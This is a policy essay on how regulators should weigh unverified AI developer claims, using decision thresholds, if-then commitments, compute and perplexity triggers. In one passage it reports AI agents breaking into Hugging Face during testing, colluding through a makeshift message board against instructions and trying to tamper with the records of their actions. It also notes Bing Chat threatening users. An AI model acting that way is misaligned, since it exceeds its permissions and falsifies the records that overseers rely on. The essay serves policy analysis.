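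Demanding proof before acting may favour the companies, even though it seems neutral, because they hold most of the evidence. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can slow the process by withholding access. Tran and colleagues suggest that industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be partly a delaying tactic, given how little evidence businesses cited in their own comments. Their study can't establish the motive, but it does suggest that a regulator who asks for proof also needs a way to obtain it.

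The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 mathematicians and other scholars, tells policymakers not to believe the hype. It objects that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can evaluate them. This encourages reporters to overrate the software and underrate the people whose earlier work it used. Kevin Weil's false claim about ten Erdős problems shows why the advice is sound. If an agency had changed its research budget because of his post, it would have relied on a statement that specialists quickly corrected.

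But the advice is about how officials should check announcements, not a prediction that the announcements will be false. A day after Anthropic released its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, officials could have learned from mathematicians that the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct. The declaration also recommends more public oversight of the AI industry and independent, publicly supported research laboratories, so it evidently doesn't treat exaggeration as a reason to leave companies alone. The laboratories would help governments with their shortage of experts who don't depend on the developers, which skepticism can't fix.

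### When officials dismiss a true claim

The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares this with hospitals, where emergency staff treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one is much worse. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings of existential risk from AI "fearmongering" and suggested that the warnings served technology companies. In his view, the editors attacked the motives of the scientists who gave the warnings, but lacked the expertise to show that those scientists were wrong.

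His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100.

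The comparison with AI is imperfect. Thiokol's engineers warned about a specific part at a specific temperature and had nothing to gain from a delay. A developer that calls its model AGI has not identified any danger, so officials have no reason under Price's principle to treat the label as a warning. The principle applies much better to OpenAI's cyber rating, which described a serious harm and came from the people who knew the model best.

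Price's principle also has trouble when either choice could lead to disaster. Someone who thinks losing a race to China would be catastrophic can use the same reasoning to oppose safety tests. Price partly answers a related worry, that people could justify almost any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that officials have to rely on experts to judge which dangers are credible, and that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. This reply helps officials dismiss invented disasters, but it doesn't help them choose between two credible ones.

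Officials can easily dismiss a true claim about AI because the same model may be excellent at one task and poor at another. An official who has watched a chatbot make a silly mistake may doubt that a similar system can break into a company's network. CFG recommends judging AI's potential impact by what it does best, since people will use it where it is strongest. That is good advice for security, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool should also consider the tool's mistakes, including simple ones.

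Astra illustrates the risk of dismissing an unverified claim. OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating on September 1, and the UK's AI Security Institute published results supporting it on December 1. A government that had treated the rating as marketing until then would have lost three months when it could have been repairing its systems. No government is known to have done this. American agencies were already preparing for AI-assisted hacking, and the British institute could publish in December only because it had started building its test network before anyone had verified the claim.

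## How should a regulator act before a claim is verified?

The AI Security Institute spent five months building its test network without knowing how soon a model would break into it. If AI progress had stalled, the institute would have wasted much of that work. Building it was still sensible, because a test network costs very little compared with the damage that an undetected hacking ability could do.

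### Weighing a needless precaution against a missed warning

Suppose a developer says that its model has a dangerous ability, and a regulator is considering one precaution, such as making hospitals install their software updates within a week. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the precaution is needless and costs C. If the claim is true, the precaution avoids a loss, and L is the size of that loss minus the cost of the precaution. On average, acting gains pL and wastes (1 − p)C, so the regulator should act when

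pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The regulator should therefore act even if the claim is very probably false. Waiting until the claim is more likely true than not would make sense only if C and L were equal.

Suppose the regulator thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true and can order a test. The test is positive for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. The test would be positive for 80 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones, so a positive result raises the probability to 80 ÷ 170, or 47%. It would be negative for 20 true claims and 810 false ones, so a negative result lowers the probability to 20 ÷ 830, or 2.4%. The threshold of 4.8% lies between these figures, so the regulator should act only if the result is positive.

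The same test is no help to a regulator who starts out much more doubtful or much more convinced.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Best decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% | Don't act, whatever the result |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | Follow the test |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% | Act, whatever the result |

With these costs, the result can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 0.6% and 18%.

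Waiting for the test can also reduce the precaution's benefit. At a probability of 10%, acting immediately gains 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 on average. Acting only after a positive result gains 0.08 × 20 − 0.09 × 1 = 1.51, so the test is worth up to 0.41 if nothing bad happens in the meantime. But if the delay would lose more than about a quarter of the precaution's benefit, it is better to act first. When a precaution is easy to reverse, the best choice is often to start it at once and lift it if the test is negative.

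### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula works only for a claim that identifies a possible loss. OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating does this, but the label "AGI" alone does not. Even then, people will disagree about the size of the loss.

Those disagreements can matter more than any test. With C still at 1, the threshold is 33% if L is 2 and 0.1% if L is 1,000. Sarma and colleagues explain why officials may misjudge both numbers. The harm from too little preparation is vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from too much is spread out and slow to appear. The latter includes compliance costs that favour large companies, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody starts.

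The disagreement is most extreme over human extinction, which some scholars treat as an infinite loss. The threshold falls to zero, and even the slightest chance of extinction justifies any precaution with a finite cost. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept this in theory but doubt that it settles much in practice, because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so holding it back could also have an infinite cost. If both C and L are infinite, the formula gives no answer.

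A second problem is that some mistakes are permanent. Once a foreign government or a criminal group has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can't take them back. This favours more caution than the averages suggest, since a regulator can lift an unnecessary delay. But regulation can also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law, so a bad statute may last for years. Caution can also do irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing polluted air.

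The calculation also assumes a single choice of whether to act, but a regulator usually has several precautions available. Each has its own threshold, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Precaution | Cost if needless | Net loss avoided if justified | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the developer for its test results | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Make hospitals update their software | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
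| Delay the model's release for six months | 20 | 30 | 40% |

A regulator who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true should take the two cheaper precautions and not delay the release. Taking one precaution can also reduce the benefit of another. In the table, the delay avoids a loss of 50 at a cost of 20, for a net benefit of 30. If the software updates already prevent 20 of that loss, the delay's net benefit falls to 10 and its threshold rises to 67%.

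### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, calls the problem of acting on weak evidence an "evidence dilemma", in a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote in their report for California. Measures taken early "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but if officials wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce.

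"Unnecessary" corresponds to C in the formula. "Ineffective" is a separate problem, because a precaution can fail even when the claim is true. A regulator who thinks a precaution has a 50% chance of working should count only about half of the loss the precaution is supposed to prevent.

The dilemma is worst when a response takes longer to prepare than the evidence takes to arrive. In early 2025 the safety report's authors found clear evidence that AI was already causing harm through scams, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking and on loss of control over AI was growing but incomplete, and some experts thought such dangers were decades away. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents had instructions to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with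 the records of what they had done, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Strong evidence on both dangers therefore arrived in about a year and a half. Winter and Bullock estimate that a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write suitable legal powers. A government that began only after the Hugging Face breach would not be ready for some time, even if it understood the evidence well.

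### How much evidence is enough?

Under the California report's view of evidence-based policy, regulators can act before harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with harms already observed. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Similarly, an official could act on a good simulation of an AI cyberattack before any real attack took place.

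They advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. This is a useful check on alarming claims. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if the instructions are on the first page of search results. A regulator assessing Astra would ask how much more damage attackers could do with it than without it.

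A model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools, depends heavily on the baseline. If officials compare each model with the one before, ten releases may each add too little risk to justify a response, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, avoids this problem. Marginal risk is also hard to measure before people have used a model, which is when regulators most need to know it.

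*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to demanding too much evidence before acting. It criticizes, among other work, an earlier article in which 17 researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of those researchers later worked on the California report.

They argue that the way evidence is produced biases it. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and many academics have worked for technology companies or taken their money. A regulator who waits for published proof will therefore tend to overlook harms that companies hide or that researchers can't easily study. Rules that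 require disclosure would help fill these gaps, so it is circular to reject such rules for lack of evidence.

History also supports Casper and colleagues' argument. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made similar arguments in 1990. These cases show that an industry can use calls for more research to delay regulation, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their opponents as a diverse group.

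One proposal is to treat substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, differently from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

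A reporting rule does little harm if it proves needless, so the calculation gives it a low threshold. It prevents few accidents by itself but, like the test in the example, can stop the regulator from making a serious mistake in either direction.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had adopted one. California has since passed its frontier AI law. Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be light because the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. The burden would be heavier for a new company without a compliance department, and 15 duties can add up to a lot of work even if each is light.

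Mandatory records would also counter the incentive to leave risks undocumented. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court may later see the documents. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer can publish its good news and avoid recording the rest. A legal duty to assess and record risks makes that harder. Developers may worry that these records will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that evidence-based policy is meant to let legislators act on what they learn.

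### Preparing for harm instead of predicting it

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on judging each claim. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend that the main approach to catastrophic risks be resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover from it. They also recommend policies that reduce uncertainty. They oppose drastic interventions based on the fear that nobody could control a superintelligent AI, and think such measures could make matters much worse.

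Resilience is useful whether or not a particular developer is telling the truth, so C is very small in the calculation. A hospital that fixes its software is safer from Astra, from a cheaper model released next year and from human hackers. The clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in June is a resilience policy.

Resilience is enough only if defenders can keep up with attackers. Chan and colleagues think defenders might keep up in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attacks and repairs. They are more worried about biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A regulator could therefore rely more on resilience after a claim about hacking than after one about biological weapons.

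The essay *AI is not normal technology* disputes the reasoning behind the strategy. It argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. Yet it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology must not slow down its own defences. People who disagree about where AI is heading can therefore agree on strengthening defences, though they may still disagree about whether more is necessary.

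### Building capacity and postponing burdens

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare to regulate AI but impose little regulation for now, an approach they call radical optionality. Governments would hire technical experts, test models, collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models from theft. They would delay burdensome restrictions until the need for them became clear.

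One reason to wait is that governments have often guessed badly about new technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. But expertise takes a long time to build, which is a reason to start now. Winter and Bullock say the UK gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and that even this is far less than the stakes justify.

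They argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, they say, the other 5% would justify its cost "a thousand times over". By the formula, a measure with a 5% chance of working is worth adopting if its net benefit, when it works, is more than 19 times its cost. They assume far more than that. For the average benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the benefit when the measure works has to be 20,000 times the cost, so a $100 million programme would need to produce $2 trillion of benefit.

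That is possible for a programme that helps to prevent a global disaster, but not for every programme an agency might propose. Agencies are also limited by expertise as well as money. Few people can test a frontier model well, and an expert assigned to a pointless project can't work on a useful one. The argument justifies a much larger budget than governments have now, but officials would still have to choose what to spend it on.

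The burden on developers could be small. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made companies report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

A more serious worry is that officials will misuse whatever capacity they acquire. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite the government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they believe officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against an American company over a contract negotiation. The same powers might be valuable in a real emergency. As a compromise, Winter and Bullock favour abilities that are hard to abuse, such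 as skill at testing models. This seems sensible, but it could leave a government able to recognise a dangerous model without the legal power to act.

Radical optionality is also vague about when governments should stop waiting. Winter and Bullock accept that serious regulation may be necessary once transformative AI is close and grave risks are appearing. Readers will disagree about whether the events of 2026 meet that description. Without an agreed signal to regulate, a government could keep preparing indefinitely.

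### Deciding in advance what would trigger a response

If-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky has promoted, supply such a signal. A developer or government states in advance that a model with a particular dangerous ability must have particular safeguards, and that the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. People who expect the ability next year and people who expect it in 2050 can agree on the same commitment, because if the ability does arrive late, the commitment will require little of them until then.

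Bommasani and colleagues describe an early case of a developer acting before a capability was proven. Anthropic had committed to stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger when the possible loss is very large. In the earlier example, a negative test still left a 2.4% chance that the claim was true. If L were 100 instead of 20, the threshold for acting would be 1%, and the regulator should act despite the negative result. Google used a different safety margin, setting an alert threshold below the level of hacking ability it considered critical. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached that threshold in 2025. Such an alert gives a developer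 some time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the critical level.

A company can rewrite an if-then commitment that it wrote itself, and if it also runs the tests, it has some influence over whether the "if" condition is ever met. A law and an outside tester would help with both problems.

Sarma and colleagues raise a further objection to what they call "trip wires", which trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about its significance when a model crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would instead have officials reconsider their plans when such events occur, for example when AI systems automate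 more than half of AI research.

That event may not be far off. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure isn't identical to the one that defines the event, but the speed of the change suggests that an annual review could easily miss the event.

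Chan and colleagues are more willing to prepare strong measures. They worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Ordinary lawmaking would be too slow, so they want governments to prepare responses now and activate them as evidence emerges. These could include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular work in data centres. They recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

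The choice between an automatic response and a review depends on how much time regulators will have. A review lets officials correct a badly chosen threshold, but it also gives a developer another chance to lobby for delay. One compromise is to make a temporary precaution automatic and require officials to decide within a few weeks whether to keep it.

### Matching each policy to its evidence

Sarma and colleagues propose tying security policy to abilities that someone has demonstrated and economic policy to effects that people can observe.

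| Policy | Evidence to act on | Preparation needed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security and safety | A demonstrated dangerous ability | Access to unreleased models and people who can test them |
| Jobs and education | Job losses, or changes in wages and productivity | Retraining programmes, and unemployment insurance and other benefits that can expand quickly |
| Research and competitiveness | None in particular | Steady funding, whatever the forecasts |

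The difference is due to timing. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company can use it. Job losses normally build up over years, so officials can measure them and adjust. Retraining every accountant because of a test score would waste a lot of money if companies adopted the technology slowly.

Sarma and colleagues admit that AI could replace many kinds of office work so quickly that workers would have no comparable jobs to retrain for. Even in a slower transition, legislators would need years to set up the programmes. Observed job losses are therefore a good reason to start payments, but waiting for them before designing the scheme would be too late.

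For security policy, it isn't clear who has to see the demonstration. OpenAI had its own test results on Astra's hacking ability three months before the public had results from a government test. Requiring an independent demonstration would have delayed any policy response until then, while accepting the developer's word would have based policy on an unverified claim. The calculation suggests letting less burdensome precautions begin on the developer's word and reserving more burdensome ones for stronger evidence. Even a demonstration on a test network doesn't fully establish the danger, which Sarma and colleagues note also depends on practical barriers to using the ability and on whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

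### Where the strategies agree and where they part

The strategies differ less in what they would do now than in what they would postpone.

| Strategy | Do now | Postpone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence first | Require disclosure and collect reports of harm | Strong measures against poorly supported risks |
| Evidence-seeking rules | Require registration, risk assessments and records | Limits on what developers may do, if the evidence is weak |
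| Resilience | Strengthen defences and reduce uncertainty | Drastic restrictions on AI |
| Radical optionality | Hire experts, test models and gather information | Rules that would slow innovation |
| If-then commitments | Agree on the trigger and the response | The response, until the trigger |

Bommasani, Casper, Winter and their co-authors all support outside evaluation of models, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. Resilience and if-then commitments need much the same information, since defenders have to know what to defend against and someone has to measure an ability to tell whether it has triggered a commitment. All of these measures impose little burden compared with delaying a model, and they remain useful if the claim turns out to be false. A regulator can therefore begin them without deciding whether to believe the developer.

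Researchers start to disagree when a measure would stop a developer from doing something profitable. Under an if-then commitment, a developer without the required safeguards must hold back its model. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wary of such a restriction if it were based on fears about superintelligence, and would put more effort into protecting the likely targets. Casper and colleagues would allow restrictions but accept that weak evidence may justify postponing them.

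They also disagree about what is politically possible. Winter and Bullock urge people who want much stricter rules to support capacity-building anyway, because a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance of passing soon. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years might answer that new agencies will take longer than that to build, and that legislators who have just funded one may feel they have done enough. That person could support the agencies but would have good reason to press for restrictions too.

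## What should the rules cover, and what should trigger them?

A new agency can do little until a law defines what it oversees and when its powers begin. Legislators can aim rules at particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, at the models themselves, or at the companies that develop them. They also have to choose a trigger that officials can measure, which rules out the label "AGI".

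### Uses, models and developers

Until ChatGPT appeared in 2022, AI regulation mostly dealt with task-specific systems, which developers build to predict one thing. In 2022 Toronto used one to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). Water samples were enough to reveal the problem because the tool predicted only one thing, and each prediction was either right or wrong.

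Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why rules written for such tools fit general-purpose models badly.

| What regulators could assume about a task-specific system | Why it fails for a general-purpose model |
| --- | --- |
| It has one purpose, so its risks are fairly predictable | The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts |
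| Testers can compare its outputs with known answers | Nobody can list all its tasks, and a new prompt or further training can change the results |
| A familiar set of experts can oversee it | Copyright, libel, fraud and biological weapons each need different experts |
| The developer knows how the customer will use it | Other companies adapt the model for uses its developer may not have foreseen |

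Wang and colleagues therefore prefer rules about what people do with AI and what happens as a result. Such rules would still apply if a claim of AGI were confirmed. A bank that refuses loans because of race breaks the law whether it relies on a clerk, a simple formula or an AGI. But regulators could no longer hope to list the risky uses in advance, since AGI could by definition do most cognitive work.

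But rules about uses can't cover everything. Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments regulate electricity directly as well as the appliances that run on it. The incidents of 2026 are a stronger argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so there was no customer and no use for a rule to cover. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would also have missed the incident.

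A rule aimed at the developer can cover what happens inside the company. California's frontier AI act does this to some extent, because the largest developers must summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This approach is weaker when a model leaves its developer's control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can change the model, and the developer may not know who is running it.

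Even Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties under three conditions: rules about conduct must be impractical, the danger must be severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. One of their examples is AI-generated sexual images of real people, which spread too quickly for takedown orders to work well. Biased hiring would normally fail the first condition, because discrimination law already applies to employers. There is a good case that AI-assisted hacking meets it, because although hacking is already a crime, an attacker may be anonymous and in another country. The UK's tests of Astra also suggest that the danger is real.

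### What triggers a duty today

The main laws on frontier models use four kinds of trigger, sometimes in combination. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, which creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
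| EU AI Act | Tests that show "high-impact capabilities" | The same |
| EU AI Act | A decision by the Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact | The same |
| California's frontier AI act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| California's frontier AI act | More than 10²⁶ operations, and company revenue above $500 million a year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risk |
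| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar compute and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. A law can easily confuse the two kinds of AI, as the earlier bill did. Wang and colleagues note that it defined AI by its ability to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", although its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly meant for generative models.

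The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed many rules on high-risk uses, including those for AI in medical devices and machinery, which now apply from August 2028. But the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, National Law Review reports. On August 2 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU began drafting the act with AI's uses in mind, but it can now enforce its rules on frontier models before many of its rules on hiring tools or medical devices.

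Compute is popular as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the EU's threshold. With the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's.

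Wang and colleagues object that a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with less compute. This is harder to answer than their objection that a threshold could also catch harmless work that needs a lot of computing, such as climate modelling. These laws apply only to general-purpose models, so that is not much of a problem for them.

California and New York use a revenue threshold to spare smaller companies the heavier duties, and officials can check revenue from a company's accounts. But revenue is almost no guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still fall below the $500 million threshold. California's act uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so even a company with fast-growing sales may have months before the heavier duties apply.

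Official designation lets regulators cover a model that falls below the numerical thresholds. Under the EU act, the Commission can consider a model's technical features and its number of business users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify. An AGI claim could influence this trigger more easily than the others, because officials could treat the announcement as a reason to examine the model. They would still need evidence that it met the legal criteria. Because designation is discretionary, developers can't be sure in advance whether the rules will apply, and they have more to gain from lobbying the people who decide.

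Of the four triggers, tested ability is the most closely tied to danger. The EU act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. That keeps the law focused on the frontier, but a dangerous model can fall below the standard when better ones appear, even though it is no safer than before. A fixed test of a particular ability, like the secret hacking benchmarks used to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" in the US, avoids this problem. But testers need access to the finished model, and the result can depend heavily on the harness.

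*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) expects the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than a mere presumption would suggest, because it gives officials a clear place to start. A model from one of today's leading developers with a serious claim to being AGI would very probably already exceed both the EU's and California's compute thresholds.

### Abilities that training compute misses

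Compute thresholds date from a period when developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. More compute and data steadily improved the predictions, and better predictions generally meant better performance on practical tasks. A regulator who knew how much compute a company was using could therefore roughly guess what its model would be able to do.

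That guess has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after pretraining, though more pretraining still helps. One technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Another is letting the finished model spend longer on each question by working through intermediate steps before it answers.

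Legislators can deal with the extra training by counting it. California's act includes reinforcement learning and other later training in its total, and the EU act's preamble takes a similar approach. But every operation counts equally toward the total, however much it improves the model. If a developer doubles the length of task a model can complete by adding 5% to its training compute, the legal total rises by only 5%.

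Longer computation at use is a different problem because it happens after training ends. With the same training compute, Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort than with no reasoning. A customer who pays for more computation can therefore get abilities that a test with less computation didn't reveal. Caputo thinks the EU act's phrase about compute used for training would have to stretch "quite far" to cover this. He recommends that regulators also monitor data, computation at use and new algorithms, while keeping the burden on developers low.

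How much these errors matter depends on what the rule requires of developers. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with the national government, starting just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that threshold because government knowledge ran out there, not because they thought danger began there. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. If such a registry included a few harmless models, their developers would only have some extra paperwork. A rule that forced companies to delay those models would be much harder to justify on the basis of compute alone.

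### Should perplexity replace compute?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and use it in shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

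To calculate perplexity, testers look at the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model reads a sentence of four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model, which gave each a probability of 1, would have a perplexity of 1.

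Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. That change looks tiny beside the difference in what the models can do, and nobody could have predicted from the numbers alone that mathematical discoveries would begin at 0.76.

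Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in training efficiency. A company that trains more efficiently can build a better model with the same number of operations, so a FLOP count would miss the improvement. Perplexity also gives officials a continuous scale, whereas benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Three OpenAI models illustrate the problem. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*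 that the later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

OpenAI's longer record has the same gap. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Pretraining then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. An official who relied on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, but would have had a useful warning about 2026.

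Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Companies may also split text into tokens differently. If the four-token sentence above were split into eight tokens and the model still gave the whole sentence a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, or 2, instead of 4, even though the model had predicted the sentence no better.

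These measurement problems have fairly simple solutions. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could easily make one set of test texts for all the companies. Testers could then calculate loss per character instead of per token.

Both Kaplan and Larsen's team raise a more serious problem, deliberate cheating. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so a company that wanted to stay within a limit would try to make its score look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, which would make its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick immediately, but to find subtler ones they would need access to the training data and methods, and they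 might not agree on what counted as cheating.

Developers could also stay within a limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns might be more dangerous. Wang and colleagues describe a similar effect in farming. EU rules covered crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed companies turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky.

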